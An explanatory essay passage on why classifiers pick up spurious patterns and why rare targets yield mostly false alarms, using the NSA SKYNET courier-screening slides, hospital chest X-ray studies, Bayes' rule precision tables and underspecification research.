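A phone's call record can be written as a string of digits, with 1 for each day it makes a call and 0 for each day it does not. The eight-day record 01100110 contains no three evenly spaced days with the same digit, but adding a ninth day always creates such a pattern. If the new digit is 0, then days 1, 5 and 9 are all 0, and if it is 1, then days 3, 6 and 9 are all 1. All 512 possible nine-day records contain a pattern of this kind, so an analyst who noticed that a phone was silent on days 1, 5 and 9 might think it was following a schedule even if it was not.

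Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to patterns of any length, if the record is long enough. Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for groups. In any party of six people, at least three all know one another or at least three are all strangers. Take one guest, Anna. She must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows Ben, Carla and Dev. If any two of them know each other, those two and Anna all know one another. If none of them do, Ben, Carla and Dev are all strangers. The same argument works if Anna is a stranger to three of the guests.

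An analyst could sort every pair of phones into a few categories, such as "often in the same place" and "rarely in the same place". For any chosen group size, a large enough collection of phones must contain a group of that size in which every pair falls into the same category. The theorem does not specify which category, so the group might consist of phones that are rarely in the same place.

The mathematician Ronald Graham conjectured an upper limit on how long a string of 0s and 1s must be to guarantee a given number of evenly spaced matching digits. For ten matching digits, the limit is about 10³⁰ digits. The length actually needed may be much shorter, but proofs of this kind give little information about long or elaborate patterns in databases of realistic size. The hotel calculation is more useful to an agency because it estimates how many coincidences a particular search will produce.

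Calude and Longo also claim that most correlations are spurious. Their argument uses compression, which shrinks a computer file by finding regularities in it. Very few of the possible files of a given length can be shrunk by much. The chance that a randomly chosen file of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6% is below 10⁻⁸². Most possible databases are therefore close to random.

This is true of all possible databases, but an agency's database is not a random choice from among them. Phone records contain plenty of real structure, since people sleep at night, go to work and call their relatives, so the proof does not establish that most correlations in such records are spurious. Calude and Longo point to many successful uses of data analysis and say they are not criticising it as such. They argue against the belief that a large enough database makes explanation unnecessary, and their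 case is good because a regularity guaranteed by size alone looks the same in the data as one with a cause.

### Couriers and traders

Some misleading patterns have a real cause and are not rare. Couriers travel for work, which explains a correlation between couriers and travel, but people in other jobs travel for work too.

Suppose an agency trains a classifier on the phones of 100 labelled couriers and 100,000 random phones from the same region. The agency assumes the random phones belong to innocent people and counts how many phones in each group regularly cross the border.

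| Group | Phones | Regularly cross the border | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled couriers | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All random phones | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| Traders among the random phones | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Everyone else among the random phones | 95,000 | 1,000 | about 1% |

Border crossing is 18 times as common among couriers as among the random phones (90% against 5%). Among couriers and traders, however, it is almost equally common (90% against 80%), a ratio of only 1.125. These ratios measure how much the feature is worth as evidence:

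odds of being a courier, given travel = odds before × (share of couriers who travel ÷ share of the comparison group who travel)

Regular border crossings multiply the odds that an unknown phone belongs to a courier by 18. If the analyst already knows that the owner is either a courier or a trader, the same travel pattern raises those odds by only about an eighth. With travel as the only feature and ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.925 for distinguishing couriers from random phones and 0.55 for distinguishing couriers from traders, where 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss.

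A test on more random phones would miss the problem, because only one in 20 of them belongs to a trader. The problem would show up among the flagged phones, since traders own 4,000 of the 5,000 innocent phones with the travel pattern. Analysts would then have to tell traders from couriers, and travel is almost no help with that. SKYNET's travel features may have the same problem, as the slides do not compare couriers with traders, lorry drivers or reporters.

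The travel link is causal, so it isn't spurious under the statistical definition. It is misleading because it seems to identify couriers but actually identifies people with business on both sides of the border. In other cases there is no causal link. If only one phone company covered the valley where the network recruited, its customers would include an unusual share of couriers. The valley would be a confounder, a factor that influences both the feature and the label. Once the recruiters moved elsewhere, the system would keep flagging the company's customers for no reason.

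The same mistake occurs with photographs. Cows in pictures usually stand on grass and camels usually stand in deserts, so, as Bell and Wang explain, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may label a cow on sand as a camel. The correlation between camels and sand is real, but the developer wanted a classifier that would recognise the animal wherever it stood.

### Traces of how the data were collected

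In a popular story about artificial intelligence, the US Army trained a neural network, a type of classifier loosely modelled on the brain, to spot camouflaged tanks. It worked perfectly in testing but failed when the Pentagon tried it. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story but finds no original source. In some versions the clue is the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film, and in others the network is meant to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The story probably grew out of a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Another popular example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, is real, but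 its developers deliberately made it flawed to see whether people would notice.

Hospital X-rays provide better evidence. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them on images from hospitals not used in training. The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

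They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. For NIH and Mount Sinai, they trained and tested on different patients. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC for each combination. The last row is for a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
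|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Name of hospital only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but within either hospital it did no better than a network trained on that hospital alone. Most of the apparent improvement came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

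The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. Bell and Wang's account implies that the pneumonia classifier had learned to detect the token, but that finding came from the hospital-identification network.

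Covering the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The networks could have been responding to differences in scanners, processing or file compression that a radiologist would never notice.

This evidence does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut, but a further experiment came closer. The researchers made five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the division of cases between the hospitals changed.

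| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC on Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network performed about equally well at its training hospitals and in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at its training hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. It is weaker evidence that doing so made them worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error are wide. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three. The clearer danger is that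 a developer who tested only at the training hospitals would expect a score of 0.93 elsewhere and get one nearer 0.8.

Labelling also contributed to the imbalance. Software extracted the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The NIH labels were stricter, so the networks may have partly learned the difference between two definitions of pneumonia. An intelligence agency would have the same problem if one office labelled people "couriers" on suspicion and another waited for confirmation. Anything that revealed which office had handled a record would then help to predict the label.

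Spurious patterns can also arise in data from a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a neural network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers only realised this after looking through the images by hand.

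Later work on Covid-19 showed how hard these traces can be to remove. Earlier datasets had known problems; for example, they compared adults with children or included images copied from low-resolution PDFs. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes an attempt to avoid these problems and crop the images to the lungs, but the networks still learned to use differences between data sources. A network trained on positive and negative cases from the same hospital system did somewhat better than chance on images from elsewhere. Nobody knows how well it could have done, because radiologists do not normally diagnose Covid-19 from a chest X-ray alone.

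Medical classifiers do not always fail in this way. *CheXpedition* (2020) reports that maps of the image regions its chest X-ray model relied on highlighted clinically relevant signs rather than confounders. It also cites a breast cancer model that worked on American patients although it was trained only on British data. Such maps are limited evidence because they show where a network found something useful but not what it found. Zech and colleagues call these methods inexact.

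A pattern can even hold at every hospital and still mislead a classifier. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A classifier that learns to spot tubes could do well in tests all over the country, then miss new patients in the emergency department who don't have a tube yet. Similarly, if an intelligence classifier were trained on couriers who had changed their phones after the police questioned them, it might learn to recognise people who had recently been questioned.

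The X-ray studies date from 2018 to 2021, and newer image models may respond to such traces differently. But the ECG models that Schubert and colleagues described in 2026 show that medical data still contain misleading patterns.

### Why training favours shortcuts

No record matches an earlier one in every respect. With 80 yes-or-no features there are about 10²⁴ possible combinations, far more than the number of phones on Earth. A classifier therefore has to give weight to some differences and ignore others. As Bell and Wang point out, infinitely many rules can fit the same training data perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one training produces.

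Training chooses among rules by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's scores are. A common version, which Zech and colleagues used, is cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to an example being a target, then:

loss for a target = −ln(p)

loss for a non-target = −ln(1 − p)

The software adjusts the classifier to minimize the average loss, which depends only on the labels and the scores, not on the reasons for the scores. Any feature that predicts the labels will lower the loss, whether it reflects courier work or the format of a timestamp.

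Suppose, for simplicity, that half the examples are targets, both in the training data and in the data the agency later screens. In the training data, a genuine feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and a spurious one 95% of the time. In the later data, the genuine feature still agrees 90% of the time, but the spurious one agrees only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

| Classifier relies on | Accuracy in training data | Loss in training data | Accuracy in use | Loss in use |
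|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always gives 50%) | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Genuine feature | 90% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.33 |
| Spurious feature | 95% | 0.20 | 50% | 1.52 |

If a classifier can use only one feature, training will make it use the spurious one. In use, it is worse than a classifier that has learned nothing, because half the time it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

Even if the classifier has both features, its decisions can still depend entirely on the spurious one. If the features' errors are independent, the best way to combine them in the training data is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The spurious feature gets ln(95/5) = 2.94, and the genuine feature gets ln(90/10) = 2.20, so the spurious feature outweighs the genuine one whenever they disagree. If the agency flags every record with a score above 50%, the genuine feature never changes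 a decision, and accuracy in use is still 50%.

The order in which a model learns features can increase its reliance on spurious ones. For each example, the pressure to change the score is proportional to the gap between p, the predicted probability of a target, and the correct answer (1 for a target, 0 for a non-target). For a target, this gap is 0.5 at the start of training, when p is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised p to 0.95, the gap is 0.05, which leaves a tenth of the pressure to learn anything else from that example. A harder but more reliable feature may then remain weak or unused.

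Bell and Wang cite experiments from 2017 to 2020 suggesting that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules, which can lead them to treat trivial artefacts as important. A feature that is simple for a network may not be obvious to a person. For example, a faint difference in image compression across a whole X-ray can be easier for a network to detect than a small shadow on one lung.

Data preparation can further increase a model's reliance on spurious patterns. Zech and colleagues followed common practice and shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. They warn that this removes fine signs of disease that a radiologist would use, and so can increase a network's reliance on confounders. An agency that reduces months of phone activity to a few averages runs a similar risk, because the averages may still show that a courier and a trader both travel a lot but lose the details that distinguish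 them.

Developers often stop training when performance on a separate set of examples no longer improves. This protects against memorising accidents in the training data, but not against a shortcut that also works in the separate set. In the X-ray study, the separate set came from the same hospitals as the training data, so the hospital remained a useful clue until the researchers made pneumonia equally common at both. Methods for finding and removing shortcuts rely on changes like this, so somebody must suspect what the shortcut is or have data in which it fails.

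## Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Even if an agency removed every shortcut from its classifier, so that the score depended only on things couriers really do, some innocent people would do the same things. Because innocent people vastly outnumber couriers, they would still account for most of the flags.

### Working out precision

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the share of flags that are right. Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Flagged targets make up b(1 − m) of all the phones screened, and flagged non-targets make up (1 − b)f, so:

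precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The rule is easier to interpret as odds:

odds that a flagged phone belongs to a target = b/(1 − b) × (1 − m)/f

Here b/(1 − b) is the odds before the flag, and (1 − m)/f is how much the flag is worth as evidence.

The *SKYNET* slides give two false alarm rates, 0.18% and 0.008%, which the NSA team measured on 100,000 random phones at a 50% miss rate. The slides do not estimate how many of the 55 million phones in the full search belonged to couriers. If 100 did, the base rate was one in 550,000. The last column of the table shows the false alarm rate at which half the flags would be right.

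| | 0.18% false alarms | 0.008% false alarms | 0.00009% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers flagged | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Innocent phones flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.05% | 1.1% | 50% |
| Analyst hours, at ten minutes a record | 16,500 | 740 | 17 |
| Analyst hours per courier flagged | 330 | 15 | 0.3 |

At the higher rate, one analyst would need about eight years of full-time work to read every flagged record once. At the lower rate, the work would take a little over four months, and about one flagged record in 89 would belong to a courier. A flag at the lower rate is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds that a record belongs to a courier by 6,250, but it raises them only from about 1:550,000 to about 1:88.

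Finding more of the couriers would improve precision very little. If the classifier caught all 100 at the same 0.008% false alarm rate, precision would rise from 1.1% to 2.2%. The assumed number of couriers matters more. At the original detection rate, precision would be about 10% with 1,000 couriers and about 0.1% with ten.

For half of the phones it flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only one innocent phone in 1.1 million. The best rate on the slides, 0.008%, is 88 times higher. A test on 100,000 phones could not confirm a rate as low as one in 1.1 million. Even if the test produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.003%, or 1,650 innocent phones out of 55 million. The 0.008% figure is also uncertain because it represents only about eight phones in the test. Its 95% confidence interval corresponds to about 1,900 to 8,700 innocent phones in the full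 search.

Published accounts differ on these totals. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* gives 99,000, but it counts people where the slides count phones. McKendrick's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) estimates that about 15,000 innocent people would be flagged even at the 0.008% rate. She applied the rate to Pakistan's whole population of nearly 200 million, but the NSA screened 55 million phones, so 4,400 is the better estimate.

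### Who gets the false alarms

Misleading patterns make the problem worse by concentrating false alarms on particular groups. If 4,400 false alarms were spread evenly across 55 million innocent phones, each phone would have a 1 in 12,500 chance of being flagged. But in the earlier example of border crossings, traders owned one phone in 20 and four-fifths of the innocent phones with the suspicious travel pattern. If they received four-fifths of the false alarms, a trader's chance of being flagged would be about 1 in 780, compared with 1 in 59,000 for everyone else.

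The total number of errors is the same in both cases, so the false alarm rate would not show the difference. Repeated screening would make it more obvious, because random glitches would flag different people each month, while a trader who kept travelling would keep getting flagged.

about:intel, a discussion site on intelligence policy, argues that inaccuracy was not the reason SKYNET gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist. Couriers and investigative reporters may both travel more than most Pakistanis and take care to communicate securely. The classifier may therefore have measured his behaviour correctly, even though he was a false alarm as a courier. Better measurement of his travel would not have helped, and surveillance that regularly picks out reporters also threatens their sources.

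### The case against searching for patterns

Years before the SKYNET slides leaked, Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that agencies should not look for terrorists in this way. Jonas was a scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

They compared the search to a medical test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and falsely flags 1% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, testing 300 million Americans would find 297,000 patients and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. A search for terrorists with the same false alarm rate would flag about three million innocent people. The comparison overstates SKYNET's false alarm rate, which was 125 times lower at its best, but understates how rare the targets are. The disease is 550 times as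 common as couriers are in the SKYNET example, and the medical test's precision, about 9%, is much higher than SKYNET's 1.1%.

Jonas and Harper also doubted that terrorism has a pattern software could learn. Card fraud models learn from many thousands of known cases a year, while major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and each is different. This objection is stronger against predicting attacks than against finding couriers, who repeat roughly the same job. Jonas and Harper also rejected anomaly detection, since terrorists could defeat it by acting normally.

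Jonas and Harper's practical example was a list compiled shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His search produced 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper considered this kind of analysis essentially useless, because more than 99% of the names were wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks.

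They are right that success in hindsight proves little, but the same list would have been extremely valuable if Asher had produced it before the attacks. There were 19 hijackers among nearly 300 million people, so a random list of 1,200 would almost certainly have contained none of them. Investigators could also have checked all 1,200 names. Low precision is a serious problem mainly when the list is long or each check takes a lot of time or money.

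A committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, examined data mining for counterterrorism in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). The committee called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It expected a search for unusual behaviour to produce more false leads than any agency could investigate, because ordinary people do unusual things all the time.

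More data can make this worse. Suppose software checks 20 unrelated habits, each unusual in 1% of people. About 18% of the population will be unusual in at least one way. With 80 habits, the figure is 55%.

The committee also thought the success of screening in business was a poor guide for intelligence work, partly because a bank can clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer, while an agency can hardly do the same with a suspected courier.

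However, the National Research Council expected pattern searches to work well where there are many labelled examples, as in baggage screening, where staff can open a bag and see whether the alarm was right. It also saw a use for searches based on patterns from earlier plots, provided that a match led only to further investigation. SKYNET was the kind of case the committee doubted, because it had only seven known couriers' phones to start from.

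### Following links from known suspects

Jonas and Harper wanted agencies to start with people they already had reason to suspect and trace their connections. They argued that this could have disrupted the 2001 attacks. In January 2000, two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur that was under surveillance. Both later lived in San Diego, where al-Hazmi's name and address were in the phone book. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it assigned one agent, who had 30 days to open a case and make some effort to find him. Other hijackers had shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number.

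Jonas and Harper admitted that this was easy to say afterwards, and an investigator in 2001 would have had other leads to follow. But their approach can work because following links raises the base rate, and by Bayes' rule a higher base rate raises precision. Suppose a known courier's phone has 200 contacts, two of whom are also couriers. The base rate among those contacts is 1%. A classifier with a 50% miss rate and a 0.18% false alarm rate would flag, on average, one courier and 0.36 innocent contacts, for a precision of about 74%. The same classifier had a precision of 0.05% when it searched all 55 million phones.

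That estimate of precision is probably too high, because a courier's relatives and business partners may travel as he does. If the false alarm rate among his contacts were 5%, precision would fall to about 9%, which is still far higher than in a search of the whole population.

An agency cannot find couriers by following links if they have no recorded contact with any known suspect, and those were the couriers the SKYNET team hoped to find. The number of linked phones also grows quickly. If each of the 200 contacts has 200 contacts of their own, two steps from the courier could bring in up to 40,000 phones and three steps up to eight million, so an agency that follows links too far is again screening the general population.

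### Ranking instead of accusing

The National Research Council acknowledged that most data-mining tools produce a ranking, but noted that an agency still has to choose a cutoff, so false alarms and misses remain. This applies even if, as a classifier's defenders can argue, a high score accuses nobody and only helps analysts decide which records to read first. Analysts with 17 hours to spare could read the top 100 records and ignore the rest, but they would still be applying a cutoff.

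SKYNET's top-ranked phones included many more phones of interest than chance would predict. The NSA was already collecting communications from six of the top 100, compared with an expected 0.13, which the team reported as a 46-fold improvement. Six is a small count, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval gives a 17-fold improvement.

This result is weak evidence of how well the classifier finds couriers. An expected 0.13 tasked phones in 100 implies that the NSA had tasked about 70,000 of the 55 million phones, 700 times the assumed number of couriers. If the 46-fold improvement also applied to couriers, the top 100 would contain 0.008 of them on average. The true improvement for couriers could be much larger, since the team trained the classifier to find them, but tests on 100,000 phones understate how many innocent phones would rank ahead of a courier in use. A courier who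 ranked second in such a test would have about 550 innocent phones ahead of him among 55 million.

McKendrick agrees that SKYNET was not effective on its own, but argues that it shows how apparently harmless data can help to identify people with close links to terrorism. In her view, well-regulated prediction could reduce the number of people under more intrusive surveillance. As an example of software that prioritises terrorist suspects, she cites an experimental algorithm that picked out the 2017 Manchester suicide bomber for closer investigation before his attack. Terrorist suspects, however, have a much higher base rate than the general public. One success is also not enough to calculate the algorithm's precision without a count of the other people it picked out.

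American officials told a similar story about a Jordanian man whom border staff turned away in 2003, partly because of a screening system. Officials later said that his hand had been found handcuffed to the steering wheel of a car bomb in Baghdad. Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, replied that the system might have found a record about the man without using any pattern. A homeland security official had said that the border officer doubted the man would obey the terms of his visa.

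### Several stages in a row

Harper's answers after a US Senate hearing on data mining quote the written testimony of another witness, Kim Taipale, who defended the technique. Taipale said that critics were wrong to judge it as a single test. A real system would start with a group in which targets were more common than usual, then use a classifier that needed few resources and missed few targets. A more accurate classifier that needed more resources would examine only the phones or people the first had flagged. Investigators could recover some missed targets by following links from confirmed ones. Taipale cited early research on model systems that had found far fewer false positives and "virtually no false negatives".

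Whether this works depends on whether the stages make different mistakes. After two stages, the odds are:

odds before × (1 − m₁)/f₁ × (1 − m₂)/f₂

Here m₁ and f₁ are the first stage's error rates on all phones. But m₂ and f₂ must be the second stage's error rates on phones the first has already flagged. The second stage's error rates on random phones can be much lower.

Suppose two more stages follow the 0.18% classifier. Each passes 90% of the couriers that reach it and has a false alarm rate of 1% on random phones. If a stage's errors are unrelated to those of the earlier stages, it will also pass 1% of the innocent phones that reach it. But suppose traders own four-fifths of the innocent phones the classifier flags, and these traders look enough like couriers to pass each later stage half the time.

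| | Couriers left | Innocent phones left if errors are unrelated | Innocent phones left if traders keep passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one stage | 50 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| After two stages | 45 | 990 | 39,800 |
| After three stages | 41 | 10 | 19,800 |
| Final precision | | 80% | 0.2% |

Chaining screening stages solves most of the false-alarm problem when their errors are unrelated. But if traders pass half the time, precision remains very low. Almost all the innocent people left at the end are traders, because the later stages have removed the people who were easy to tell apart from couriers.

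Three classifiers that use phone records and learned from the same few couriers are likely to share mistakes. A stage based on different evidence, such as an informant's report or the content of messages, is more likely to distinguish a trader from a courier. An agency could check by measuring each stage's false alarm rate on the records that the previous stage flagged. No such figures are public for SKYNET, so chaining is a plausible defence, but there is no public evidence that it worked there.

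Harper objected that starting with a high-risk group was a form of cheating, because researchers do not know in advance where terrorists are. This is too strong, since an agency can have good independent reasons to concentrate on one region. He also objected to using confirmed targets to find missed ones, although investigations do sometimes confirm targets. His better argument was that if the system performs well only with links, the links may account for most of its performance. Taipale said only that chaining could reduce false positives "perhaps to acceptable levels", and that real systems needed more research.

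### What a false alarm costs

At the 0.008% rate, analysts would spend about 15 hours reading records for each courier flagged, which an agency might consider acceptable. This estimate assumes that ten minutes is enough to tell a courier from a trader. If analysts could not clear one in ten of the innocent people flagged, 440 people would need a fuller investigation. At one 40-hour week each, this would take 17,600 hours, about 24 times as long as the initial reading. Jonas and Harper's main practical concern was that investigating innocent people would take time away from genuine leads.

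False alarms intrude on the privacy of innocent people. The National Research Council pointed out that without a near-perfect profile of a terrorist, no system can show analysts only terrorists' records. Investigating the people it flags means examining more of their private information, and can lead to inconvenience or a loss of freedom. When the Senate questioned Harper, Senator Arlen Specter mentioned a newspaper report about an airline pilot who had been stopped dozens of times when returning from abroad because data mining kept turning up his name.

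Jonas and Harper proposed a legal standard for investigating someone because of a pattern. They based it on a Supreme Court case in which a police officer stopped men who repeatedly walked past a shop and looked in. The men's behaviour fitted planning a robbery and did not fit any common innocent activity. Regular trips across a border would fail this test where traders also make them.

Some defenders of bulk screening say that privacy is lost only when a person looks at the data, which would limit the harm to the owners of the 4,400 wrongly flagged phones. about:intel disagrees, arguing that automated analysis also gives agencies power over people and may make them afraid to communicate freely. The European Court of Human Rights also rejected the defenders' view in *Big Brother Watch*. On their view, screening affects the owners of all 55 million phones, and a false alarm means that a stranger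 also reads about where an owner went and whom they called.

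## Whether testing and retraining can remove spurious patterns

An agency cannot avoid false alarms about innocent people who behave just as couriers do, but it could avoid the ones caused by a shortcut, such as relying on the format of a timestamp, if it knew its classifier was using one. The standard test of a classifier rarely reveals such shortcuts.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

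In a held-out test, developers set aside a random part of their labelled examples, train the classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. This catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the held-out examples contain the same shortcut. If one office entered all the courier records and its software writes dates in an unusual format, the held-out courier records have that format too, and a classifier that looks only at the format will get a perfect score.

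The test estimates the classifier's average loss on new records from the same distribution as the training data. That estimate may not hold for records from another region or a later year.

A stronger shortcut can even improve the score if a developer has only biased data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment with software that finds buses and trucks in pictures. The researchers strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type in the training data by raising the setting that controlled it from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on the biased pictures, but the score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

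### Equal scores, different behaviour

In that experiment the shortcut improved performance on the biased data, so training rewarded it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem. A training procedure can often produce many classifiers that score equally well on held-out data, some relying on shortcuts and some not, and which one it produces is more or less arbitrary. The researchers call such a procedure underspecified.

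Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate that difference but not β and D separately. If β is 0.2 a day and D is ten days, infections initially grow by about 10% a day, and about 15% of the population is infected at the peak. If β is 0.6 a day and D is two days, the initial growth is the same, but only about 1.5% is infected at the peak. Testing on the early data therefore can't show which pair of values is right.

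To see whether this happens with large classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training. The researchers then ran stress tests on all 50 to check how they behaved under conditions that the ordinary test leaves out.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
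|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs but differed much more on some of the stress tests. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the damaged ones.

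How much a model relies on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed used in training. The researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed well with human judges (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions therefore relied on gender much more than others, but their similar agreement with human judges would have given developers no reason to prefer one over another.

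Simpler models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure from mostly British data. Many genetic variants occur together so often that the data cannot show which of them matters, and each score used a different selection. A score's performance on new British patients was only weakly related to its performance on patients from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the scores ranked in the same order for both groups). Phone features such as a courier's number of trips, number of masts used and distance travelled will also rise and fall together, so a classifier could rely on any of them and perform similarly.

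An agency can look for underspecification without new labels, because counting disagreements between models does not require knowing which answer is right. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of photographs of the same types of object in unusual settings. An agency could train its phone classifier 20 times with different seeds and compare the top 500 phones from each run. If a phone appears in only two of the lists, its place is largely due to chance, but the classifiers may still share a shortcut even when a phone appears in all 20.

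### Testing on other data and on edited records

The most direct check is to test the classifier on data from another place or period. The pneumonia networks performed much worse on X-rays from Indiana than on X-rays from their own hospitals. An agency could similarly train on couriers from one country and test on couriers from another, if it had confirmed couriers in both. If it had 20 in the second country and the classifier missed ten, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 27% to 73%. A test that small could expose a complete failure but could not distinguish a good classifier from a mediocre one.

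Splitting the data by date takes less work. The agency could train the model on couriers it had identified before a certain year, then test whether the model finds those it identified later. This reveals patterns that have gone out of date, but it misses spurious patterns that persist across both periods, such as those created by the habits of the office that labels the records.

An agency must also avoid using the same test twice. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a report by a group of scientists who advise the US government, warns that this kind of evaluation "only works once". If developers improve the model in response to a poor result, they have used the test data for training, and the next result will overstate the model's performance. A company can collect a fresh test set, but an agency with 20 couriers set aside for testing may use all of them in its first test.

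Other stress tests edit existing records. The agency changes only one detail that should not matter, such as the phone company, and checks whether the score changes. This works even with a single courier. A cruder version deletes a whole type of input. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines models that rate answers to questions about pictures. Removing the pictures showed that the models had learned text-only shortcuts that worked on familiar data but failed on new data. Changing the training to counter these shortcuts raised average accuracy on six sets of unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%.

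Both tests depend on someone suspecting the right detail. They can also create impossible records, such as a phone using a phone company with no masts in its area, and the classifier's scores for them are hard to interpret.

### Training for the group with the worst results

D'Amour and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy separately for different groups, since an average can hide a complete failure in a small one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known example called Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier could misclassify all 56 and lose only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on data with the same mixture.

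Sagawa and colleagues changed what training tries to achieve. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), concentrates on whichever group is doing worst:

ordinary training: minimise the average loss over all examples

group DRO: minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

Each group is a combination of a label and a suspected shortcut, so Waterbirds has four: each type of bird on each background. The software gives every group a weight and repeats these steps:

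1. Pick a training example and calculate its loss.
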